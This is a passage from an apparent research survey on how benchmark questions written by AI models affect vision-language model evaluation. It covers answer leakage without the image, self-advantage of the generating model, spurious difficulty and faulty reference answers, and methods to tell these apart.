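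Human-written answer options can also hint at the correct answer. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of medical image questions, including quizzes that the journals *JAMA* and *NEJM* publish for doctors. Open models scored 62.6% on average with the complete question, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the options. A model built to guess from the options and some information about their form and source scored 51.7% on the *JAMA* quizzes, where chance is 25.0%.

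The score without the image is hard to interpret because a patient's history is legitimate evidence and may be enough for a diagnosis. Cues in the answer options are more clearly a flaw. In 306 questions, the correct option was longer or more specific than all the others, which textbooks on exam writing have warned against for decades. After GPT-5.4 rewrote options to remove this cue, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, and models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often. Wang and colleagues had tried to preserve the medical content, but more detailed distractors may also be more convincing, so the length cue may not explain the whole drop.

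### Leakage by question source

These results don't show whether questions written by people or by models are easier to answer without the image overall. The driving study has the highest blind score, but its distractors came from a model with little exposure to such videos, and no person wrote options for the same clips. MMMU's questions require college knowledge, while VSI-Bench includes questions about the size of a room, so differences between their blind scores reflect the subject matter more than who wrote the questions.

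Two comparisons are more direct, because they use the same kind of image for both sources of questions. The first, an old one, is between COCO-QA and COCO-VQA. Both draw on the same collection of photographs, but a program made COCO-QA's questions from captions, while crowdworkers wrote COCO-VQA's. The caption "A boy is playing Frisbee", for example, becomes "What is the boy playing?" Models that were never given the images scored about 50% on COCO-QA and 49.6% on COCO-VQA. The sets also differ in other ways, since COCO-QA has only four types of question and 435 possible answers, all single words.

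The second comparison, in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), uses 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks, each with its original question. A modern VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote four new questions about each image. It wrote one from the image alone, and was also given the original question or a series of simpler questions for the others. Six small open models then gave free-form answers to all five questions, with and without the image.

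Without the image, the models averaged 6.4% on the original questions and 3.0% on those that Gemini wrote from the image alone. On the other three versions, they averaged between 3.5% and 7.7%. By this measure, Gemini's questions revealed their answers about as rarely as the originals did.

The lower figure of 3.0% is less impressive given how hard Gemini's questions were. Gemini was told to write very hard questions, and the same models averaged only 18% on them with the image, compared with 50% on the originals. Blind accuracy was about one sixth of accuracy with the image on Gemini's questions and about one eighth on the originals.

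The original questions also aren't a purely human-written set, because they come from a mixture of sources, including at least one benchmark built from templates. Singla and colleagues ran the blind test only on small models and didn't train any of them on the text first. A larger model might answer more of the questions from general knowledge, and a trained one might find patterns in Gemini's questions that an untrained one can't.

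The evidence for shortcuts is strong for multiple-choice and template-based questions, but it doesn't extend to the gaps on open-ended questions. In PolyChartQA, for example, the best models scored 9 to 27 points higher on GPT-4.1's questions than on human-written ones. Open-ended questions lack the answer options that provide the most damaging cues, and nobody can guess a value like 43.6 from a question's wording. Shortcuts are still possible with free-form answers, as the green trees in COCO-VQA show, and a question about which method performs best may have a predictable answer. But it is a conjecture that such cues make GPT-4.1's questions easier. Testing it would require running a model on both sets without the figures, before and after training it on the questions' text. If accuracy were equally low on both sets, the gap would have to come from what a model has to see to answer the questions.

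## Scores of the model that wrote the questions

GPT-4.1 scored 27 points higher on the PolyChartQA questions it wrote than on those the student wrote, while Claude and Gemini gained 9 and 12 points. GPT-4.1's generator advantage, the part of its gain that the other models don't share, is about 16 points. Experiments on text show that such advantages exist and suggest they come more from faulty reference answers than from familiar wording. For images, PolyChartQA has the clearest sign of an advantage, but it used only one generator. The few visual studies with several generators found no advantage, although they were too small or too loosely controlled to rule one out.

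### Telling an advantage from an easy test

The difficulty of a model's questions can make it look as if the model gained an advantage from writing them, or hide a real advantage. In *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 58.5% of its own questions, 64.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 72.6% of Claude 3 Opus's. Gemini probably scored lowest on its own questions because they were harder, since GPT-4 Turbo and Claude also did worse on them.

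To separate the two effects, several models can each write a test, and all of them can then answer every test. For a generator G:

advantage = (G on its own test − G on the other tests) − (other models on G's test − other models on one another's tests)

The second bracket measures how easy G's test is for the other models. It leaves out their scores on their own tests because they may have an advantage there too. Gemini scored 10.2 points lower on its own maths questions than on the other models' questions, and the other two models scored 10.7 points lower on Gemini's questions than on each other's. Gemini's advantage is therefore about half a point, which is negligible for a set of 40 questions.

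### Self-bias in Silencer

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, used human-written benchmarks as the point of comparison. Seven language models each generated a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, and all seven answered every test. They also answered questions from two human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. To adjust for difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

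R(model, test) = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = R(model, its own test) − R(model, human-written test)

Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these are about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

The figures for individual models are less reliable than these averages. A model that has seen MATH in training will do unusually well on it, which makes its self-bias look too small. Yuan and colleagues found signs of this in some models. The average isn't distorted, because the seven models were also the reference group. Their relative scores on any test must average 1, so when memorised questions raise one model's relative score, the others' scores fall by the same total amount.

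The researchers then measured three possible causes separately. To test wording, they had each model paraphrase the human-written questions before answering them. To test the choice of questions, they had each model answer its own questions after o3-mini, standing in for a person, had reworded them and supplied the reference answers. To test wrong reference answers, they kept the human-written questions but scored each model against reference answers it had supplied itself.

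| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Wrong reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong reference answers had by far the largest effect. A model that makes a mistake when it writes a reference answer will often make the same mistake when it takes the test. It then gets credit for a wrong answer, while a competitor that solves the problem correctly loses a point. The three effects add up to more than the total, so they overlap. The effect of wrong answers may also be overestimated if the human-written questions were harder to answer than the ones the models wrote.

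In Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called Silencer, the generators pool their lists of topics, paraphrase each other's questions, and revise their reference answers after seeing the other models' answers. In a larger experiment, these steps lowered self-bias in mathematics only from about 0.12 to 0.10. Mixing all the generators' questions into one benchmark lowered it to 0.02, and giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with those of the whole mixture lowered it to 0.014.

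Most of the improvement therefore came from dilution, since only a seventh of the questions in an equal mixture from seven models are a given model's own. With equal weights, self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. The mixture also raised the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written questions from 0.655 to 0.833 across all the settings.

Many faulty answers remained, however. The share of reference answers that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. A model that wrote none of the questions may still be at a slight disadvantage against models that wrote some.

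### Writing the test and marking it

If a model both writes the questions and marks the answers, its own responses can benefit from each role. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated these two effects using translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English.

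To isolate the effect of writing the test, the researchers scored the translations with an automatic metric unrelated to the three models. They then had each generator mark the translations of its own texts. In both cases, they calculated:

bias = model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

Rank 1 is the best, so a negative value means that a model does better in its own ranking than in its competitors'.

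| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Model wrote the texts and marked the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When a model did both the writing and the marking, it always ranked itself first. Claude gave itself an average rank of 1.12, while both of its competitors placed it last, at 1.56 and 1.78. Marking had a larger effect than writing. When the models marked translations of human-written texts, the bias was between −0.30 and −0.44.

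One reason for the writing effect is that models avoid texts they can't translate. In the first version of the experiment, each model wrote a text together with its translation. When the models wrote only the source texts, the translations were worse, especially Gemini's. Its error score on Bemba rose from 2.73 to 8.49.

Bias remained even when the models wrote only the source texts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to repetitive writing in languages the models handle poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive, and Gemini translated such texts better than its competitors did.

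More varied texts helped only partly. For each model, the researchers selected the 50 texts least like its other texts. Using these instead of a random 50 changed the writing bias from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.05 to +0.05 for Claude.

The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. On open-ended chat prompts in English, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude. But GPT-4.1's bias was −0.21, about the same as its −0.22 on prompts in Bemba, so poor command of a language can't fully explain the bias.

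Most visual benchmarks are in English and have fixed reference answers, which should limit repetitive writing and biased marking. Vision has a closer parallel to avoiding difficult texts: a VLM may avoid asking about details it can't read.

### The excess gain in PolyChartQA

PolyChartQA has only one generator, so the student's questions have to serve as the comparison. GPT-4.1's excess gain is its own gain minus the average gain of the other two commercial models:

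27.0 − (9.2 + 12.3) / 2 ≈ 16.3 points

GPT-4.1's advantage is 17 points with step-by-step prompting, 15 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 13 with Gemini as the judge, with a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. Because the advantage remains when Gemini is the judge, it didn't come from GPT-4.1 marking its own answers.

GPT-4.1 had the lowest score of the three on the student's questions, which left it the most room to improve. But it also removed a much larger share of its errors than the others did:

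| Answerer | Wrong on human-written questions | Wrong on GPT-4.1's questions | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.0% | 19.7% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | 25.1% | 27% |

The mix of question types can't explain much of the excess either. It accounts for roughly 3 to 6 points of each model's gain, so it could produce a difference of at most about 3 points between models.

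Having only two sets of questions is a harder problem. GPT-4.1 may be unusually good at its own questions, or unusually bad at this student's. Questions that another model wrote about the same figures would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Efat and colleagues didn't collect any.

### Three possible causes

A model may interpret a question more easily if the phrasing resembles its own. *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (2025) found recognisable habits in the questions that four models wrote about images: those by three GPT models resembled one another more than they resembled Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the driving study by Kulgod and colleagues, the model that wrote the questions also scored highest without the video, perhaps because it detected patterns in its own distractors. But PolyChartQA has no distractors, and wording had the smallest effect in Silencer, so familiar wording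 is unlikely to account for most of a 16-point excess.

**Questions limited to what the generator can see.** The student deleted drafts whose reference answers GPT-4.1 had got wrong, and this filter alone can create an advantage. Let *p* be GPT-4.1's chance of answering a given draft correctly, and μ the average of *p* over all drafts. If only questions with a correct reference answer survive and GPT-4.1 later tries them afresh, its expected score is:

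E[p²] / E[p] = μ + Var(p) / μ

Suppose GPT-4.1 has a 90% chance on half of the drafts and a 30% chance on the rest. It would score 60% on all the drafts but 75% on the survivors, a gain of 15 points. Another model, with chance *q* of answering each question, would gain:

Cov(p, q) / μ

If the other model's chances of answering correctly vary as much as GPT-4.1's and the correlation between the two is 0.5, it gains 7.5 points. The filter makes the test easier for both models, but more so for the one that wrote the questions, as in PolyChartQA. These numbers are invented, so they show only that the explanation could work.

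The student may have missed some of GPT-4.1's misreadings when checking its answers. A slightly wrong value on an axis with few labels is easy to overlook, particularly for someone who has already seen the proposed answer. If GPT-4.1 repeats such an error when it is tested, it can gain an undeserved point, and a more accurate model can lose one.

About 9% of the reference answers would have to be wrong to explain the whole excess of 16.3 points. This assumes that GPT-4.1 repeated every mistake and that the other models read those charts correctly 80% of the time, in which case a share *e* of wrong reference answers would create an excess of 1.8 × *e*. An error rate of 9% is possible with a single checker, but a second check of a few hundred questions would show whether it is that high.

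Wrong answers dominated in Silencer, where no person checked them. In PolyChartQA, the student's check probably reduced repeated mistakes but strengthened the filter, so the filter is more likely to be the main cause. Nobody has tested this.

### Evidence against an advantage

When Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo recreate DROP, the model scored 22.5 points higher on its own questions than on the human-written ones. Llama 3.3 gained even more, 24.1 points. The four models that hadn't written the questions gained 20.4 points on average, only 2.1 fewer than GPT-4 Turbo. On CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo gained 3.0 points, 4.8 fewer than the others' average of 7.8.

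The samples are small, so an advantage of several points could have gone unnoticed. But the result also fits the explanation based on reference answers. People supplied the answers to the recreated questions, so GPT-4 Turbo couldn't benefit from repeating its own mistakes or from a filter that favoured questions it could answer.

Several other text studies found no advantage. GPT-5.1 scored 35.5% on its own psychiatric cases in *MentalBench* (2026), compared with 36.7% on Gemini's and 36.0% on Qwen's. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a Gemini model did better than GPT-4.1 even on scenarios GPT-4.1 generated. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports that none of four model families scored highest on its own test. This last result is weak evidence, because a model can have an advantage and still score lower than a stronger model.

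The most useful visual experiment is in *ProMQA-Assembly* (2025), a benchmark of questions about videos of people assembling toys. Three models each wrote questions, and a person selected 20 valid ones from each model. All three models then answered the selected questions, and a person marked the answers.

| Answerer | GPT-4o's questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's questions | Gemini 2.0 Flash's questions |
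|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 |

By the formula above, the advantage is 5.0 points for GPT-4o, −7.5 for Claude and 5.0 for Gemini, or 0.8 on average. With so few questions, the margin of error on the average is roughly 10 to 15 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point advantage.

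In the full benchmark, GPT-4o wrote 599 questions and a person wrote 47. With plain prompting, GPT-4o scored 4.5 points higher on its own questions than on the person's, while six other VLMs scored 3.6 to 17.6 points lower. This gave GPT-4o an advantage of about 13 points on its own questions compared with the other models. But when GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it scored 9.1 points lower on its own questions than on the person's, and the advantage disappeared. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and 47 human-written questions are too few to show which result is more accurate.

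In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025), three VLMs added descriptive details to human-written questions about photographs, and all three answered every version. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on the questions it had modified than on those the others had modified. Since the models only edited existing questions, the comparison mainly tests the effect of their wording, not their choice of what to ask.

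*Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) describes a similar check on a benchmark with questions generated by Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. One model did not do significantly better on its own questions than on the others'. The paper doesn't name the model, give its scores or mention any adjustment for difficulty. If the model's own questions were harder, that could have hidden an advantage on them.

### Leads that may only reflect ability

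Other benchmark builders compare the generator's whole model family with the remaining models. In *SAFIRE* (2026), a Qwen model wrote multiple-choice questions about images of fire and smoke. Qwen models averaged 64.6% on these questions, and other models averaged 60.6%. Qwen models could have gained the 4-point lead because one of them wrote the questions, or they may be better at this task.

In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the generator's family scored 5.9 points higher overall. Their lead was not unusually large on the model-generated tasks compared with the benchmark's other tasks, so it was probably due to general ability rather than an advantage on those questions.

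Zheng and colleagues found that most model families scored slightly higher on their own questions, while Claude and Qwen3 models scored lower. They point out that a family may look disadvantaged simply because it writes harder questions.

Some benchmark builders try to limit the advantage without measuring it. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of body movements in first-person videos, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate questions and also tested it on them. Gemini could only fill in fixed templates, and the correct answers and distractors came from existing annotations. The builders also removed questions that Gemini and at least one other model answered correctly without the video. These measures leave Gemini little chance to introduce its own mistakes or phrasing, but *SOMA* has no questions from a second generator to show how well they worked.

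### What a multimodal study would need to show

A convincing study would have at least three VLMs from different developers write questions about the same images, with the same mix of question types. People would write another set. Every model would answer all the questions, and a judge from outside the question-writing models' families would grade free-form answers.

A positive average in the formula above, with similar results for most of the generators, would be evidence of a general advantage. If only GPT-4.1 had a large excess, the cause would more likely be something specific to that model. The human-written set would also show whether GPT-4.1 is unusually weak on human-written questions in general or only on those one student wrote.

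The study would need far more questions than the 20 per generator in ProMQA-Assembly. With 300 per generator, the margin of error on the average advantage would be about 4 points, small enough to detect an effect a third the size of PolyChartQA's excess.

To find the cause of the advantage, the researchers could keep every draft question that makes sense, including those with wrong reference answers, and score the models in stages. They would score the models first against the generators' own answers, then against answers that people had worked out without seeing them. Any drop in the advantage would show how much of it came from generators repeating their own mistakes. Removing the drafts that each generator had answered wrongly would then show how much the usual filter adds. Finally, a model that hadn't written any of the questions could paraphrase them all. If an advantage remained with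 paraphrased questions, human answers and every sensible draft included, it would have to come from what the generators had chosen to ask.

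## Generated questions designed to be hard

When builders try to make a benchmark hard, models can write questions and answer options that VLMs get wrong at least as often as human-written ones. But a low score alone doesn't show that a benchmark is demanding. VLMs may fail a question because it requires careful looking or reasoning, because the builders chose it because particular models got it wrong, or because its reference answer is wrong.

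A question's difficulty is real if models fail because they lack an ability it requires, and spurious if they fail because the question is unclear or its reference answer is wrong.

### Harder options for existing questions

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, present AutoConverter, a system that starts from an image, a question and its correct answer, and adds three distractors. GPT-4o does all the work, using a different prompt for each role:

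1. Five proposers suggest distractors, each based on one kind of error: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data, or following a bias in the question.
2. A reviewer comments on how plausible and difficult each distractor is. The proposers then revise their suggestions and drop any that are too close to the correct answer.
3. A selector picks the three hardest distractors.
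4. An evaluator rates from 1 to 5 how certain it is that only one option is correct. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, up to three times.

For example, for a question about which city had the driest March, one proposer might suggest the city whose colour in the legend is most similar, and another might suggest the city with the driest year overall.

To compare these distractors with human-made ones, Zhang and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and replaced only the wrong options. The table shows results on MMMU, the benchmark of college-level questions. The correctness rating is the evaluator's average rating, and accuracy is the average across four small VLMs.

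| Source of the distractors | Correctness rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.59 | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o with a one-sentence prompt | 4.59 | 46.0% |
| AutoConverter | 4.69 | 40.7% |
| AutoConverter without the reviewer | 4.64 | 42.7% |
| AutoConverter without the refiner | 4.28 | 37.8% |

Simply asking for three distractors made the questions easier than the originals, while AutoConverter's full process made them about as hard as the originals. The remaining difference of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. Two of the four VLMs scored lower with AutoConverter's options than with the human-made ones, and the other two scored slightly higher. On seven other datasets, VLMs scored about the same or lower with AutoConverter's options.

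The last row of the table is a clear case of spurious difficulty. Without the refiner, model accuracy fell by another 2.9 points, but the correctness rating also fell, which suggests that some of the new "wrong" options were right. A benchmark builder who looked only at model accuracy would have chosen this version.

GPT-4o also gave the correctness ratings, and the refiner kept rewriting options until the rating was high enough. AutoConverter's slightly higher rating is therefore weak evidence that its options are sounder than human-made ones. Human checks are more informative. Zhang and colleagues ran AutoConverter on 9,450 questions from 20 datasets, and six doctoral students checked 2,400 of the results, including every question rated below 5. They judged 95% of the questions rated 5 to be correct, compared with 84% of those rated 4, 63% of those rated 3, and about half of those rated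 1 or 2. The ratings therefore help to find faulty questions, but the refiner stops at a rating of 4, where roughly one question in six is still faulty.

After removing the faulty questions that the students found, the researchers published the other 9,018 as VMCBench. Nobody had checked about 7,050 of these, all of which were rated 5. If 5% of them are faulty, as in the sample, the benchmark contains about 350 faulty questions, or 4% of the total. AutoConverter isn't responsible for all of them, since 59% of the errors that the students found came from the original datasets' reference answers.

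People answered 91.7% of VMCBench questions correctly in a separate test. About a quarter of their errors were on ambiguous or unanswerable questions, and most of the rest were on questions that required extensive knowledge. The best of the 33 VLMs tested, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 85.0%. If 4% of the questions are faulty, they account for at most about a quarter of its errors, so most of the difficulty comes from valid questions.

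However, GPT-4o wrote only the distractors. The questions and correct answers came from existing datasets, so the results don't show that GPT-4o can write equally hard questions. The results also don't apply to benchmarks with free-form answers, such as PolyChartQA, which have no distractors.

### Opposite answers for paired images

*NaturalBench* (2024) used ChatGPT to write its questions and made them hard mainly through the choice of images. It started with captioned photographs and searched for confusing pairs using CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that measure how well a text fits an image. If S is the fit between an image and a caption, a model matches two photographs correctly when S(image 1, caption 1) and S(image 2, caption 2) are both higher than S(image 1, caption 2) and S(image 2, caption 1). *NaturalBench* kept pairs that the models failed to match correctly. The photographs in these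 pairs usually look alike and have similar captions.

In the first collection, this search produced about 2,000 pairs, and people discarded about 800 in which one caption could describe both images. ChatGPT then received the captions for each remaining pair, but not the images, and wrote two yes-or-no questions. The correct answer to one question is "yes" for the first image and "no" for the second, and the other question reverses this. ChatGPT also wrote multiple-choice questions with the same structure. Two people answered each question for each image and could also choose "unanswerable". The builders kept the question only if both people answered correctly.

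Pairing the images prevents a model from succeeding without them. Suppose that a blind model answers "yes" to a question with probability *p*. It has no way of knowing which image goes with the question, so *p* is the same for both. Its expected accuracy over the pair is:

[p + (1 − p)] / 2 = 50%

Suppose a question has a different correct answer for each of two images, and a model that can't see the images gives one of those answers with probability p. Its chance of answering correctly for both images is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. For all four combinations of two images and two questions, the chance is at most 1/16, or 6.25%. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question never gets all four right. These limits hold however much the model has learned about typical answers, so they also apply in the stricter blind test, which uses a trained model. After training on half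 of the questions without images, GPT-3.5 still did no better than chance on the other half.

VQAv2, an earlier benchmark, also paired images that had different answers to the same question, but people had to look through up to 24 similar images to find each match. CLIP and ChatGPT automated most of this work.

The main score in NaturalBench is the share of groups in which a model answers all four combinations correctly.

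| Answerer | Single answers correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |

The scoring rule, which requires all four answers to be right, makes the gap between people and models look larger. On single answers, o3 was right 86.1% of the time, only 11 points behind people. If it made its errors independently, it would get all four answers right 0.861⁴ = 55% of the time, which is almost exactly its actual score.

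High human accuracy shows that few of the questions are faulty. It is also partly a result of selection, because the builders removed any question that either of two people got wrong. This filter probably removed some questions that people find hard but can answer with enough care.

The choice of image pairs could have made the benchmark especially hard for some VLMs. Many of the VLMs tested use a version of CLIP to process images and may confuse the same pairs. But VLMs with other image encoders also did much worse than people, so this can't be the whole explanation.

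Many errors came from a preference for one answer, such as "yes", rather than an inability to tell the images apart. To measure this, the builders compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers. For each group of four, they moved the cut-off between the answers until the model gave each one twice. This raised GPT-4o's group score from 40.5% to 75.6%. The original errors are still real failures, because the correction uses knowledge of the benchmark's design that a model wouldn't have in normal use.

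### Questions written from the image alone

Singla and colleagues tried to make the wording of the questions harder without changing the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four questions about each of their 540 images, and the hardest was the one it wrote from the image alone. For that question, they told Gemini to require several steps of visual reasoning, avoid describing what the image showed, and make sure there was one clear answer that anyone could verify from the image. Gemini also had to write out its reasoning before giving the reference answer.

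Every model scored far lower on these questions than on the images' original ones. However, for six of the eleven models, the paper's overall score is 6 or 16 points lower than the total implied by its results for each category of image. The table shows both figures for a selection of models.

| Answerer | Original questions | Image-only questions, overall score | Image-only questions, total from categories |
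|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 35.9% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8% | 38.4% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 31.6% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 33.3% | 49.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The image-only questions are harder than the originals by both the overall scores and the category totals, but the size of the drop is uncertain for the stronger models. The ranking of these models also depends on the measure used. The small Qwen3.5-9B is the best of all eleven models by the overall scores, which would be surprising, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B is ahead by the category totals.

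Gemini had no visible advantage on its own questions. Its score fell by more points than those of Claude, GPT-5 mini or either Qwen model in the table, in every set of results. People had corrected Gemini's reference answers in this study, so the result fits the explanation that generator advantages come largely from uncorrected reference answers.

Reviewers changed 42.8% of the reference answers for the image-only questions, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three versions. Asking for very hard questions evidently led Gemini to write many that it couldn't reliably answer. Without the review, VLMs would have lost points for answering such questions correctly.

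It's unclear how many of the original answers were wrong. Pairs of reviewers agreed 98.3% of the time on whether an answer was correct, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Together, these figures imply that reviewers marked about 7% of the answers as wrong, so many of the changes may have been to wording or format.

The tests without images showed that the text of these questions rarely gave the answer away. But a low score on those tests doesn't mean a question is sound, because models will also fail a question that is ambiguous or has a wrong reference answer, with or without the image.

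To look for evidence that the questions were answerable, Singla and colleagues gave models related questions and answers about the same image as hints. The most helpful kind of hint raised accuracy by an average of 8 to 18.5 points, depending on the version. Some of that gain may have come from hints that supplied part of the answer. The researchers couldn't run this test on the image-only questions, which had no source questions to use as hints. Reviewers saw Gemini's proposed answer when they checked each question, and the study doesn't report how well people do without it. It is therefore unclear how much of the hardest set's difficulty is real.

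### Benchmarks built by a system of agents

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* automates more of the process. A user describes an ability to test, and GPT-6.1-Sol splits the request into one to three tasks, searches existing datasets for suitable material, and sets how many items each dataset should supply. For each item, the model proposes two or three ideas, develops one, writes the question and answer, reviews the draft, repairs it if necessary, and reviews it again.

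The system also uses a weaker model's mistakes to make questions harder. For the seven benchmarks that combine images and text, Qwen3.8-27B answered a first set of 200 questions. GPT-6.1-Sol checked the reference answers to the questions Qwen got wrong and set aside any that looked doubtful. It compared the remaining errors with similar questions Qwen had answered correctly, then wrote advice on making new questions harder. The system used this advice to build a new set, and repeated the cycle once more for three of the benchmarks.

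A generated question can be hard without mainly testing vision. In one example, the system took a photograph of a German Shepherd with a breed label, looked up the breed's history of keeping flocks inside unfenced grazing areas, and wrote a question about how to divide herding duties between a dog and its handlers. A model has to recognise the breed, but most of the added difficulty lies in knowing its history and applying it.

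The researchers compared six of their benchmarks, including some with audio, to the original tasks for the same source material. Models scored between 80% and 100% on the original tasks and 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on the new questions. Because the tasks also changed, as in the German Shepherd example, these drops don't measure how much harder a model can make a question about the same skill.

Scores on the seven image-and-text benchmarks varied widely:

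| Answerer | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol (generator) | 95.4% | 91.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.9% | 84.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 91.5% | 88.5% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.2% | 56.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (supplied the errors) | 63.8% | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.1% | 35.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.6% | 26.0% | 55.5% |

The questions are hard for the smaller open models and fairly easy for the strongest ones. GPT-6.1-Sol's score may be inflated because it generated the questions, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, which comes from another developer, still matched the reference answers about 92% of the time. Faulty reference answers can therefore explain little of the smaller models' low scores, unless Gemini often made the same mistakes as GPT-6.1-Sol.

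Human reviewers reached a similar conclusion. With help from GPT-6.1-Sol, they checked the reference answers to all the questions and judged 98.2% of the items correct. Two reviewers also examined 50 items from each benchmark and found that almost all used the source material and tested the intended ability. However, GPT-6.1-Sol also wrote the reference answers, so its help in checking them could have led reviewers to accept some of its mistakes.

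Building new questions around Qwen3.8-27B's errors may have made the benchmarks harder for that model than for others. It still scored higher than older Qwen models of similar size, but it might have done even better on questions that didn't target its weaknesses. Testing several models on both the first and revised sets could show whether Qwen3.8-27B's score fell by more than the others'.

### Telling real difficulty from spurious difficulty

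A model's score alone can't distinguish a hard benchmark from a faulty one. Let *f* be the share of faulty items, *a* a model's accuracy on the sound items, and *g* how often its answer happens to match the reference on the faulty ones. Its score is:

(1 − f) × a + f × g

In a hypothetical benchmark where a fifth of the questions are faulty, a model that answers 90% of the valid questions correctly and matches the reference answer on a quarter of the faulty ones would score 77%. A model could get the same score on a harder benchmark with no faulty questions.

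Human accuracy on the same items helps to separate the two. If people answer a share *h* of the sound items correctly and also match the reference on a share *g* of the faulty ones, the gap between people and the model is:

(1 − f) × (h − a)

In the example, people who answer 95% of the sound items correctly would score 81%. The model scores 77%, only 4 points lower, so most of the 23 points it loses can't be evidence of a weakness specific to the model.

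People checking the questions have to answer them without seeing the reference answer, as they did for NaturalBench, because errors in a proposed answer are easy to overlook. They also need the relevant knowledge, since most human errors on VMCBench came from missing knowledge rather than faulty questions. Low human accuracy is therefore a reason to inspect the questions but doesn't prove that they are faulty.

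Further tests can distinguish the main causes of low scores:

| Cause of low scores | People answering the same items | Models not used to build the benchmark | Scores after people correct faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater demands on sight or reasoning | Do well, given enough time and knowledge | Also score low | Change little |
| Selection against particular models | Do well | Score higher than equally capable models used to build it | Change little |
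| Ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers | Often disagree with the reference or one another | Also score low | Rise |

A generator that tries to write very hard questions will also make more mistakes in its reference answers, as Gemini seems to have done. Keeping only the questions that models fail then raises the share of wrong answers further. Suppose 5% of the drafts have wrong reference answers, and a model answers 80% of the sound drafts correctly but never matches a wrong reference answer. If the builders keep only the drafts that the model fails, they keep a fifth of the sound drafts (19% of all drafts) and all of the faulty ones (5%). Faulty questions then make up 5 / (19 + 5), or about 21%, of the finished benchmark. Human checks therefore matter most after the builders have selected the hard questions.

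A question can be truly difficult for a model without being visually difficult. If a blind test shows that the model needs the image, researchers can ask again with an accurate description of the relevant details that doesn't contain the answer. A large improvement would suggest that the model had trouble seeing those details, while continued failure would point to a problem with reasoning or knowledge.

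Benchmark builders who can't afford to have people answer every question can start with those that seem most likely to be flawed. Questions that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones are worth checking, since invalid items in BenchBench tended to separate models poorly. Questions are also worth checking when strong models from different developers agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer.

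## Effects on model rankings and on measured progress

Model-generated questions are more useful for choosing between models than for tracking progress, which requires knowing how good the best models are. They usually separate strong models from weak ones much as human-written questions do, but they are unreliable for comparing models of similar ability, especially when one of those models wrote the questions. Scores that combine both kinds of question can overstate how well models do on human-written ones, while benchmarks that keep only the questions models got wrong can understate it.

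### How closely two rankings agree

Researchers often compare rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of models, they check whether both tests put the same one ahead. If *C* pairs agree and *D* pairs disagree among *n* models:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and exactly reversed rankings have a τ of −1.

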